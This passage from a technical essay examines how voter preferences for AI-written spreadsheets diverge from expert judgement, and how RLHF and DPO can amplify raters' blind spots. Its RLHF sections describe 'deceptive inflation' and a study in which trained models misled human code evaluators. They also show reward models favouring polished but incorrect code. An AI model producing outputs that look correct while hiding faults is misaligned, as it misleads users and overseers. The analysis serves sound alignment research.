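Still, votes on a related task show a similar pattern. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models analysed users' own data and wrote full reports. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. The researchers fitted the same kind of extended Bradley-Terry model with nine features, each measured in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, and the same increase in tables multiplied them by 1.58. Word count had no clear association with winning once the other features were included, so these voters don't seem to have rewarded length for its own sake. Analyses that took longer to run also won more often, with odds 1.59 times as high per standard deviation, perhaps because the models had done more work.

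These voters also thought they were judging accuracy. Of the 1,751 votes with a reason, 48.5% cited accuracy and 31.8% cited better charts. But Sun and colleagues also identified 37 pairs in which three language models, acting as judges, agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Voters chose the more correct report in only 15 of these pairs (40.5%). With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, so voters may not have favored either kind of report. The judges chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, but they had also decided which report was more correct, so the two judgments were not independent.

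### Different requests, different preferences

The arena's overall coefficients average over people who want different things. When Kundurthy and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each type of request, some coefficients changed sign. Number formats, which control how a figure appears without changing its value, had a coefficient of +0.61 for finance requests and −5.38 for academic ones. Increasing the share of formatted cells by ten percentage points would move an even chance of winning to 51.5% for finance requests and 37% for academic ones. Kundurthy and colleagues suggest that academic users want raw values at full precision.

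That explanation is reasonable, but the academic result is weak. Only two of the 29 features were significant for academic requests, about as many as chance would produce if none of them mattered. The p-value for number formats was 0.04. The adjustment that moved Claude Opus 4.5 from first to ninth place for academic requests, the study's most dramatic change of ranking, relies on the same uncertain estimates.

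The evidence on borders is somewhat better. Workbooks with borders did better for finance (+0.57) and for operations and supply chains (+0.71), but worse for creative requests (−0.87), and all three results were significant. This makes sense because borders help separate the rows of a budget but may interfere with a drawing made of coloured cells. Across the five types of request, 26 of the 145 coefficients were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, so preferences probably differ by task, even if some of the individual differences aren't real.

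Splitting the votes also makes real effects harder to detect. For finance, the coefficient on formula error rate was −1.36, almost the same as for the whole arena, but it was not significant (p = 0.23). The smaller number of votes is enough to explain the higher p-value, so the result doesn't show that finance voters tolerate broken formulas.

### What was wrong with the losing workbooks

The 29 features can't show whether a workbook left out half of what the user asked for, or whether its profit figure updates when the price changes. Kundurthy and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5 mini, look for such faults in the losing workbooks.

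The researchers first gave a language model 260 contests and told it which workbook had lost each one. The model explained what was wrong with each loser, and the researchers used software to group similar explanations, then edited the groups into a list of tags. GPT-5 mini then applied the tags to the loser of every contest with a clear winner. A workbook could receive several tags. "Numerical computation failure", for instance, covers formulas that run but are wrong, such as one that multiplied a share price by 10 for no reason. "Integrity failure" covers faults like the typed profit figure in Version Q.

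The table shows how often four of the models' losing workbooks received some of the tags.

| Model | Contests won | Missing parts of the request | Integrity failure | Numerical failure | Poor presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.5% | 18% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 24% | 35% | 20% | 88% |
| Grok 4 | 35.0% | 44% | 27% | 11% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.7% | 86% | 53% | 35% | 87% |

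For Claude Opus 4.5, the paper's table gives 74% for integrity and 52% for numerical failures, the figures used here, but its text swaps them. Both rates are high either way. Presentation was the most common complaint, at 57% to 96% depending on the model.

Kundurthy and colleagues conclude that Claude models lose mainly because of faults in correctness and traceability, which non-experts find hard to detect. But if most voters can't detect a fault, it is unlikely to be why they voted against the workbook. Claude's winning workbooks may have had the same faults, but GPT-5 mini tagged only losers, so there is no rate among winners to compare with the 74%. For the same reason, the high rates for poor presentation don't show that presentation decided the votes. GPT-5 mini also worked from the files' contents, which show every formula, while a voter has to click on a cell to see its formula.

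The tags are only moderately reliable. To check them, five spreadsheet experts looked at 50 losing workbooks and named the most important fault in each. GPT-5 mini's tags included that fault in 78% of cases, but the average loser received 3.49 of the seven possible tags, so random tagging at that rate would have included the experts' choice about half the time. A judge that gave nearly every workbook the presentation tag would also match the experts in nearly every case where they chose presentation.

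### What finance professionals expect

Finance has unusually explicit rules about how a workbook should look and work, so it is a good field for comparing votes with professional standards. Wall Street Prep, a banking training company, teaches the usual blue type for inputs but puts it on a yellow background so users can see at once which cells to change. Slides from the Financial Modeling Institute (2018) use capitals for the rule against hardcoding.

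The FAST Standard (flexible, appropriate, structured and transparent) recommends that every sheet have the same column layout and, where possible, the same time periods in the same columns, because reviewers are more likely to miss serious errors when these shift. A calculation should appear only once, and any sheet that needs the result should link directly to the original calculation, not to another link, so that a reviewer can reach the source in one step. Modellers should also never release a workbook that relies on circular formulas, where a result depends on itself and Excel has to find it by repeated approximation.

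The arena's 29 features cover few of these rules beyond colour coding and typed constants. Finance voters seemed to reward colour coding. For finance requests, the score for following the colour convention had a coefficient of +1.63 (p = 0.02), the largest of the four significant ones. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a workbook that follows the convention fully would beat an otherwise equal one that ignores it 84% of the time. Over the whole arena, the coefficient was +0.56 and not significant, as one would expect if the convention matters mainly to people who know it. Typed constants had no significant effect in finance.

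### How the experts rated the same workbooks

To compare votes with professional judgement, Kundurthy and colleagues took 52 finance contests that had a clear winner. Five experts from investment banking and private equity, each with at least two years' experience of financial modelling, rated the 104 workbooks without knowing which model had written each one or whether it had won. They opened each file in Excel, checked its formulas and scored it from 1 to 5 on six criteria, with 3 meaning acceptable. Three experts rated each of 15 workbooks, and one rated each of the other 89.

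The average overall score was 2.87. Workbooks scored highest on formula conventions (3.34) and freedom from errors (3.28), and lower on practical usefulness (2.69) and modelling conventions (2.61). Colour and formatting came last, averaging 1.95. More than three-quarters of its ratings were 1 or 2, the scores for garish, excessive or random colouring under the rating instructions.

Voters preferred coloured backgrounds across the arena as a whole, but the data don't show that finance voters reward the colouring that experts dislike. For finance requests alone, the coefficient was +0.65 with a p-value of 0.53, so the effect could lie in either direction. The low scores are also compatible with finance voters' apparent liking for the colour convention, because a vote only picks the better of two workbooks. Voters could choose the workbook that was closer to the convention every time, even though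 no model followed it consistently.

Newer systems still have some of these problems. *MBABench* (2026) tested agents on finance tasks, using much more recent models than the arena. It reports that the versions of Claude and ChatGPT built into Excel often used inconsistent font colours and left out unit labels. Agents also typed in values that should have been formulas. The values were usually correct, which suggests that the agents had calculated them elsewhere and pasted them in.

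### Do experts and voters agree?

The experts gave the workbook that won the vote a higher overall score than the loser in 22 of the 52 pairs and a lower score in 17. The other 13 pairs tied, partly because the researchers rounded each overall score to a whole number. Excluding ties, experts and voters agreed in 22 of 39 pairs, or 56.4%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

With only 39 pairs, the true rate of agreement is very uncertain. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ pairs, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

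$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $\hat p = 0.564$ and $n = 39$, the interval runs from 41% to 71%, so votes might carry no information about what experts think, or a useful amount. Kundurthy and colleagues describe the agreement as "only modestly above chance", but the data can't establish that it is above chance. If the rate stayed at 56.4%, excluding 50% from the interval would take about 240 pairs without ties. Even if the true rate were 71%, experts would disagree with the voters on nearly three pairs out of ten.

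The experts did not agree well with one another, either. On the 15 workbooks that three of them rated, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 across the criteria. Alpha is interpreted like Cohen's kappa, but it works with more than two raters and can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 3 and 4. Values this low mean that one expert's score poorly predicts another's, and most of the workbooks had a score from only one expert.

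Some of the disagreement may come from conflicting conventions. The experts' instructions called for expenses to be either all positive or all negative. The FAST Standard uses positive numbers for expenses on calculation sheets and negative numbers on summary sheets, so a workbook that follows it could lose marks. The instructions and the FAST Standard also give blue type different meanings.

Noise in the experts' scores makes voters look less accurate than they are. Suppose one workbook in each pair is better, the experts' scores identify it 70% of the time, and experts and voters make mistakes independently. Voters who picked the better workbook 66% of the time would agree with the experts in only 56.4% of pairs, since 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.564. The 70% is a guess, but the example shows that low agreement need not mean voters choose almost at random. A stronger study would have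 several experts rate every pair and compare the votes with their combined ratings.

### Has anyone trained a model on the votes?

Kundurthy and colleagues did not train a model on their votes, so their warning about preference data is an inference from what voters chose. The inference is plausible, since both RLHF and DPO favour whatever distinguishes winners from losers. But a trained model could also learn qualities that the 29 features don't measure, including good ones. Claude Opus 4.5 still led GPT-4o by 333 points after the adjustment for features, so voters were also responding to something else.

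In the version of their paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Kundurthy and colleagues announce the release of the requests, workbooks and votes, and suggest that the votes could help train other models. The dataset is publicly available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, under the account of Longitude Labs, the company to which several of the researchers belong. The company lists no public models there. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a model on the votes.

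Researchers who train models for spreadsheets have mostly rewarded correct results instead of votes. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) describes agents that learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching a reference workbook. *SheetAlign* (2026) draws its training tasks from the 5,925 Excel tasks released with that project and also rewards correct results. This method needs a known right answer, which an open-ended request, such as one for a hiring tracker, doesn't have. For data-science reports, Sun and colleagues propose combining votes, which would reward clarity and usefulness, with automatic checks, which would reward correct methods.

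## What does RLHF do to correctness when raters miss faults?

When raters overlook broken formulas, the language model may or may not learn to produce them. That depends on what the reward model learns from the raters' choices and how strongly training then pushes the language model towards high reward scores.

### One score for every quality

A reward model gives each workbook a single score, so strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. For the user, other strengths usually can't make up for a missed functional requirement. A profit figure that ignores the price can't help the user choose a price, however clearly the workbook labels it. Yet the arena's votes imply that extra colour can offset failing formulas, and a reward model that fits those votes well would score workbooks similarly.

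In the pricing example, Version P has a working formula and no decoration, while Version Q has colours and notes but a typed profit figure. Suppose that 57% of raters prefer Q. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores Q higher by

$$r(x,Q) - r(x,P) = \log\frac{0.57}{0.43} \approx 0.28.$$

This small gap fairly reflects how divided the raters were, but the trained language model's outputs are much less evenly split.

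### From 57% to 94%

For these two workbooks, the first section's formula for ideal RLHF training, in which $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, gives

$$\frac{\pi(Q\mid x)}{\pi(P\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Q\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(P\mid x)} \times \left(\frac{0.57}{0.43}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the starting model writes both equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model writes Q about 16.8 times as often as the other, or about 94% of the time when it writes one of the two.

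Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the same relation for any two outputs on which raters disagree. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so Q's 94% share is at the low end of what this range produces. With $\beta = 0.05$, Q's share is 99.6%, and with $\beta = 0.01$, P practically disappears.

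Amplification can also help when raters disagree because of random mistakes. Slocum and colleagues point out that favouring the majority then removes some of the noise, much as a majority vote would. But it can't correct a mistake that most raters share, so a modest change in what raters check can reverse the outcome. Suppose that raters who click on the profit cell always choose P, and that 80% of the others choose Q. If 30% of raters click, Q wins 56% of the votes and the trained model writes it 92% of the time. If 45% click, those figures fall to 44% and 8%.

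These figures assume perfect training, which a real run may not achieve, and equal starting probabilities for P and Q. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) explains that two independently generated responses usually have very different starting probabilities, especially when their lengths differ. If the starting model wrote P nine times as often as Q, the same 57% of votes would raise Q's share to 65%, not 94%. With a large enough initial imbalance, P could remain more common than Q despite the votes.

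### When a model can have both polish and function

A language model could also write a workbook with Q's colours and P's formula. Suppose, as in the first section, that a working formula adds $a$ points to the score and presentation adds $b$. Suppose also that the starting model writes all four combinations equally often: plain or polished, with a formula or a typed number. The table shows what ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce. In every row, 57% of raters prefer Q to P.

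| What raters value | Working formula after training | Polished after training |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation only ($a=0$, $b=0.28$) | 50% | 94% |
| Presentation, and formulas a little ($a=0.1$, $b=0.38$) | 73% | 98% |
| Presentation, and formulas more ($a=0.3$, $b=0.58$) | 95% | 99.7% |

So training can improve function even when most raters prefer the broken workbook, as long as raters give working formulas some weight of their own. If they give none, training doesn't push the share of working formulas up or down, so that share stays at 50%.

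Function can still get worse as a side effect. Suppose that raters value only presentation and don't care whether the profit figure is typed in or calculated by a formula. The starting model types it in for 80% of its polished workbooks but only 20% of its plain ones. If it writes both kinds equally often, half of its workbooks have a working formula. Training raises the share of polished workbooks to 94%, and the share with a working formula falls to 23%.

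### When raters see only part of an output

Many raters will see a workbook's displayed values but not its formulas. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of this kind of situation, in which a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief.

For a workbook $y$, let $d(y)$ be what the rater sees and $r(x,y)$ the value that the rater would give it after seeing everything. Let $B(y' \mid d(y))$ be the probability, in the rater's mind, that the workbook behind the display is $y'$. RLHF then learns the score

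$$r_{\text{seen}}(x,y) = \sum_{y'} B\big(y' \mid d(y)\big)\, r(x,y').$$

RLHF learns how good a workbook appears to the rater, averaged over what the rater thinks its hidden contents might be. A reward model may receive the whole file as input, including every formula, but it learns to predict the choices of people who may not have looked at the formulas.

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater has fixed values and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that the same output always looks the same, and that the developers have unlimited comparisons. Training then finds a model with the highest possible average score. They leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

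Under these assumptions, RLHF favours the model whose outputs look best, which may not be the model whose outputs are best. Suppose that these are different models, and that neither is optimal by the other's standard. Lang and colleagues prove that the best-looking model must then have at least one of two faults when compared with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate its outputs by more on average, and its outputs look better to them.
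- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate its outputs by less on average, but the outputs are worth less.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. A model that generates workbooks would show it if training improved the visible summary while the totals behind it stopped updating. Overjustification could be notes beside every cell that prove the formulas work but make the sheet tedious to use. The theorem does not give the size of either effect, and there is no conflict if the workbook that looks best is also the best one.

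If raters never check for formulas behind the displayed values, RLHF gives Q the same score as the first section's third workbook, which has Q's colours but P's formula. Ideal training then leaves the relative frequency of the two workbooks unchanged. If the starting model typed the figure instead of a formula in 40% of these workbooks, the trained model would too, unless developers added an automatic check to the reward.

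More votes may not help. Suppose raters assume 90% of such profit cells contain a formula. A rater who gives a formula 1 point and a typed number 0 expects a cell to score 0.9. So does a rater who gives both 0.9, and so does one who gives a formula 0 and a typed number 9. If raters hold this belief in every comparison, all three make the same choices, and collecting more votes cannot distinguish them.

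Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even when developers know exactly what raters believe, though in other cases it disappears. For example, if raters thought formulas were likely in some workbooks and unlikely in others, developers who knew those beliefs could infer from the raters' choices how much they value formulas. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for what the rater could see found it in three. But the researchers had specified the simulated rater's beliefs themselves, and nobody has such a precise account of what people believe about a workbook they have glanced at.

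Real raters also differ from the ones in the theorem. Some click on cells and others don't, so two people can see different parts of the same file. Some see the formula but misread it. Lang and colleagues think their assumption that raters choose rationally is optimistic, and they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice as in theory.

### Do code reward models prefer style to substance?

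Code is usually visible to raters, but a reward model can still learn to judge it by its presentation. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was the standard early test of this. In its code section, GPT-4o answered each of 228 programming problems several times, and unit tests identified one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. GPT-4o then wrote plainer and shorter versions of both. This let the researchers compare, for example, a short correct answer with a long, neatly formatted wrong one.

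The reward model with the best overall average chose the correct answer in 30.7% of the code pairs where style favoured the wrong one. It scored 46.6% on such pairs across chat, code, mathematics and safety together. Guessing would score 50%.

A low score could mean that the model can distinguish correct code from incorrect code but gives more weight to formatting, or that it can barely distinguish them, so that even a small weight on formatting decides the result. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) provides evidence that helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers trained a reward model on about 75,000 preference pairs and estimated how each pair affected its style bias. They then changed the weights of the pairs, reversed the labels of about 5% of them, and trained the model again. The table shows its accuracy on RM-Bench before and after these changes.

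| Subject and training data | Style favours correct answer | Styles match | Style favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Chat, reweighted | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Code, original | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Code, reweighted | 73.2% | 52.9% | 29.4% |

In chat, the original model could often identify the correct answer when styles matched, and reweighting allowed it to do so when style favored the wrong answer. In code, its accuracy was close to chance when styles matched, so it had little ability to identify the working program even without the influence of style. Reweighting also didn't remove the style bias in code. A model with no style bias and no ability to tell which program worked would score about 50% in all three columns. A second set of weights, which targeted each subject separately, raised the last figure for code by only 2.1 points,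 with a standard error of 2.2.

Some of this bias probably came from the preference data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the longer response won 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. In reward models trained on such data, this mild imbalance became a strong link between length and reward. The bias can therefore be amplified in the reward model, before reinforcement learning starts.

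Reward models may also respond to the writing style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured this across several reward models and found a small average effect, associated with about 1% of the variation in how they ranked responses. For individual models, the share was 4% to 16%.

Language models used as judges have related problems. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judges rated code more favourably when it had longer variable names or comments declaring it correct, though neither changes what the program does. Newer judges may be more prone to rejecting correct work. Farrag describes a 2026 test in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A developer who used such judges to label data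 would discard some correct designs but reward few faulty ones.

### How newer reward models compare

Reward models have improved a lot since RM-Bench appeared. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of them trained on 26 million selected preference pairs. The best listed RM-Bench average for an 8-billion-parameter version based on Qwen3 is 82.6%, compared with 70.1% for the leading model in 2024. That average covers all four subjects, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was in code.

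In their benchmark of code comparisons, Paul and colleagues tested reward models on ordinary pairs of correct and faulty programs, and on pairs that other researchers had altered in ways that tend to mislead automatic judges. They also had each reward model rank 40 solutions to the same programming problem and measured how well it placed fully correct solutions in its top ten. The ranges in the table cover C++, Java and Python.

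| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | Altered pairs | Correct solutions in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 52–54% | 25–29% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 87.3% | 57–58% | 90–91% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 72–75% | 95–96% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 72–75% | 95–96% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 81–83% | 97–99% |

The first three models are almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs but differ greatly on the other tests. This matters for RLHF because training searches for outputs with high scores, and a reward model that usually picks the better of two typical programs may still give its highest scores to incorrect programs. Athene-RM-70B was far worse than Skywork-Reward-V2 at ranking solutions, although it was slightly more accurate on ordinary pairs and is nearly nine times as large.

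Paul and colleagues trained the two Themis models themselves, on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Many pairs came from changes that programmers had made to real software, with the later version labelled as better. Others came from programming contests or from correct answers into which the researchers had inserted bugs. The main part of the training loss was the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for votes. The results therefore suggest that a reward model trained with this formula can learn a good deal about whether code works if the labels depend on whether it works. The test on ordinary pairs may favour Themis because some of the test material came from sources similar to those of the training data, though the researchers used different software projects for each.

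They also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, each on pairs chosen for a single quality. The version trained on correctness scored 90.3% on correctness, while the one trained on readability and ease of maintenance scored 76.6%. The second version could therefore still recognise working code to some extent, perhaps because clear code is more often correct, or because both versions had already learned from a broader set of preferences.

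*BigCodeArena* includes a benchmark, BigCodeReward, that compares code reward models' choices with about 4,700 human votes. A high score shows that a model agrees with the voters, not that it can identify correct code. If the voters missed a bug, the benchmark marks a model right for missing it too.

### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how people's judgements of programs change after RLHF, something reward-model benchmarks don't show. Ten student programmers evaluated a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

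The reward in this experiment approximated raters' judgments with two simple tests, rather than a model fitted to votes. Its correlation with the evaluators' ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between the evaluators themselves. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward covers only part of correctness, but not how often ordinary preference data has this effect. The group of evaluators was also small, and the rise in their individual error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Correctness did rise when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the full set of tests, so the training method could improve the programs.

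### When votes do penalise faults

RLHF amplifies a small preference for working formulas just as it amplifies one for polish. The arena's votes imply that a workbook has about a 53% chance of beating an otherwise equal one in which 10% more of the formulas fail. If a reward model learned this preference exactly and the starting model wrote both workbooks equally often, the trained model would write the one with fewer failed formulas 79% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and almost always with $\beta = 0.01$.

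Colouring cells would prevent this improvement only if it competed with fixing formulas, for example because the model had learned to write elaborate sheets that it couldn't calculate correctly. The votes would help only with faults that influenced them, such as visible error messages.

Lang and colleagues cite an earlier, more optimistic proof about raters who see everything that matters and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, these raters' choices determine the value of every output up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best model. To see everything that matters in a workbook, a rater would need to open the file and understand its formulas and what happens when inputs change.

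Some developers try to bring raters closer to this ideal. For the human-checked part of their data, Liu, Zeng and colleagues required annotators to have a language model run code and verify that it was correct before they chose a winner. Annotators could use other tools but remained responsible for the final judgement. This procedure may have contributed to the strong results of Skywork-Reward-V2, but language models labelled or filtered most of the 26 million pairs, so the results don't isolate the effect of running the code.

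A more accurate reward model should produce a better language model, but the direct evidence is limited. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models that other researchers had trained against them. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the language models' performance. For code, they used accuracy on pairs with matching styles, because they expected the style of programming answers to vary little. Four reward models are too few to show how much a given improvement in judging code would improve the code that a language model writes.

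## What does DPO learn from pairs of structured outputs?

DPO trains the language model directly on pairs, so the result depends on how the two outputs in each pair differ. Some pairs of structured outputs differ by a single token, the fragment of text that the model writes at each step, while others share almost no cells.

For one pair, a DPO training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

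$$q\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad q = \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l) - s_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that raises an output's log-probability fastest, so each step pushes the model towards the winner and away from the loser. The weight $q$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model's writing could degenerate.

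### Two formulas that differ by one token

Suppose that cell C1 of a workbook holds a tax rate of 20%, and that a rater prefers the formula `=B6*C1` to `=B6*0.2`. For simplicity, treat `C1` and `0.2` as one token each. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it, so its logarithm is a sum. Both outputs begin with the same text, up to `=B6*`, and the terms for that text cancel. If nothing follows the formula, the loss for the pair is

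$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{C1}}}{p_{0.2}} - \beta\log\frac{p^{\text{ref}}_{\text{C1}}}{p^{\text{ref}}_{0.2}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the current probability of a token after `=B6*` and $p^{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the starting model.

The label now bears on one decision, whether to link to the rate or type it in. But the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how large either one is. With $\beta = 0.1$, these two results of training have the same loss:

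| | `C1` | `0.2` | Any other token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.693 |
| Result A | 60% | 6% | 34% | 0.572 |
| Result B | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.572 |

In result B, the model writes the preferred formula less often than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability moves to something equally good, such as `$C$1`, which refers to the same cell, but harmful if it moves to `20%`, which is another typed number, or to `C2`, which is the wrong cell.

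### Why the preferred output can become less likely

If training could adjust each token's score independently, `C1` would always gain. But a language model uses the same parameters for every token, so pushing one output down can drag a similar one down with it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the effect of one small step. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. The changes in these log-probabilities are approximately

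$$\Delta_w \approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta_l \approx C\,(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2),$$

where $C$ is a small positive number. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large when the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 5$, the winner's log-probability falls by $C$ and the loser's by $4C$. The gap between them widens, as DPO requires, but both outputs become less likely.

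In a workbook file, thousands of tokens may follow the formula. Even if they are the same in both versions, their terms don't cancel, because they follow different text. Yuan and colleagues analysed such a pair in a simplified model. They found that one training step leaves the tokens before the difference unchanged and makes the preferred token more likely, but makes the shared tokens after it less likely. DPO pushes the probability of the shared text up after `C1` and down after `0.2`. The downward push is stronger because gradients are larger for less likely tokens, and the analysis assumes that the shared text is less likely after `0.2`. This push also affects the shared text after `C1`, because the two contexts are so similar.

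The preferred answer's probability falls further when the two answers share more text. Yuan and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-2, a small early language model, by training it to label the mood of short messages. When the answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When the same extra words followed both answers, it became less likely, and adding more words increased the drop. Training on two long workbook files that differ by a one-token correction near the top might have a similar effect.

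DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when each answer is a single token. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on one prompt at a time, and the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%, averaged over ten runs. Training another model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Yuan and colleagues had proved that single-token answers avoid such problems, but their proof assumes that training changes only the model's last layer. Razin and colleagues also allowed the model's internal representations of the text to change.

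In Razin and colleagues' tests on chat data, the number of edits between two answers poorly predicted the fall in the preferred answer's probability, although Arka Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that pairs with few edits cause it. A measure of how similarly the model represents the two answers internally predicted the fall much better. Two formulas that differ by one token are probably similar by that measure too, but none of these studies tested workbooks.

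Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for code in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They tracked the probabilities of several programs for each of 500 problems during training. Under DPO, the preferred programs, the rejected programs and the similar programs they tracked all became less likely. The probability moved to whichever output was already most likely, which may not be correct.

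### Keeping the winner likely

Pal and colleagues proposed a repair called DPO-Positive. As Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking DPO*, it adds a penalty whenever the winner is less likely than under the starting model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_w - s_l - \lambda\max(0, -s_w)\big).$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the DPO scores of the winner and loser, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The score $s_w$ is negative exactly when the winner has lost probability. In the example above, result A keeps its loss of 0.572. The loss for result B rises to 0.665 with $\lambda = 5$, which is still lower than the loss without training, and to 1.93 with $\lambda = 50$. Pal and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024).

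DPO-Positive's penalty discourages the winner's probability from falling but does little to raise it. Cho and colleagues point out that the model can still reduce the loss indefinitely by making the loser ever less likely. In one of their toy problems, DPO-Positive left the winner's probability almost unchanged. When they trained a small language model, however, the winners became more likely under DPO-Positive and less likely under plain DPO.

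Developers can also add a supervised term, which rewards the model directly for making the winner more likely. Cho and colleagues warn that at common settings this term pulls on the winner at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so it can dominate training. They propose limiting how much the model can gain by making the loser less likely. On an instruction-following test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 after plain DPO, 72.5 after DPO-Positive, 73.5 with the supervised term and 74.3 with their own method. Each score comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't test code.

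These small differences may not be reliable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after a correction for the number of tests. It also reports that a supervised term largely prevented the fall in likelihood, but the model still got worse at tasks outside its training.

Another option is to change the pairs. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs in which both answers were often refusals. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers the model represented least similarly, the refusal rate rose, and by more than when they added a supervised term to the loss. Applying this filter to formulas might remove the pairs that differ only by a single fault.

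*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes a version of the DPO loss that might avoid this. It compares only the replaced text with its correction and omits everything after the edit, so the shared text there has no terms in the loss that could lower its probability. The paper leaves testing it to future work.

### Two workbooks that differ in hundreds of cells

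The two workbooks in an arena vote usually differ in layout, colours, labels and formulas all at once. The DPO score of each file is a sum over its tokens, so the training step is

$$q\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})\right],$$

where $y_{w,t}$ is token $t$ of the winner and $y_{w,<t}$ is the text before it. Every token in the winner has the same weight $q$, whether it belongs to a correct total or a yellow background. If the winner also has a broken formula, DPO pushes the model towards that formula too.

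As in the pricing example, a single pair doesn't identify which difference decided the vote. Over many pairs, features that raters like appear more often in winners than in losers, so DPO's updates toward them add up. For features that raters ignore, the updates mostly cancel, but not completely. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, exactly one workbook has a certain feature. If raters ignore it, its wins and losses will typically differ by about 32 ($\sqrt{1000}$) by luck. If the feature wins 53% of the time, as the arena's votes imply for a workbook with ten percentage points fewer failing formulas, the expected difference is 60, which is large enough to detect. But if only 50 pairs differ in that feature, the expected difference is 3, while the typical difference from luck is about 7. More votes would help DPO learn about a rare fault, but they wouldn't help it distinguish working formulas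 from neat formatting if the two always appeared together.

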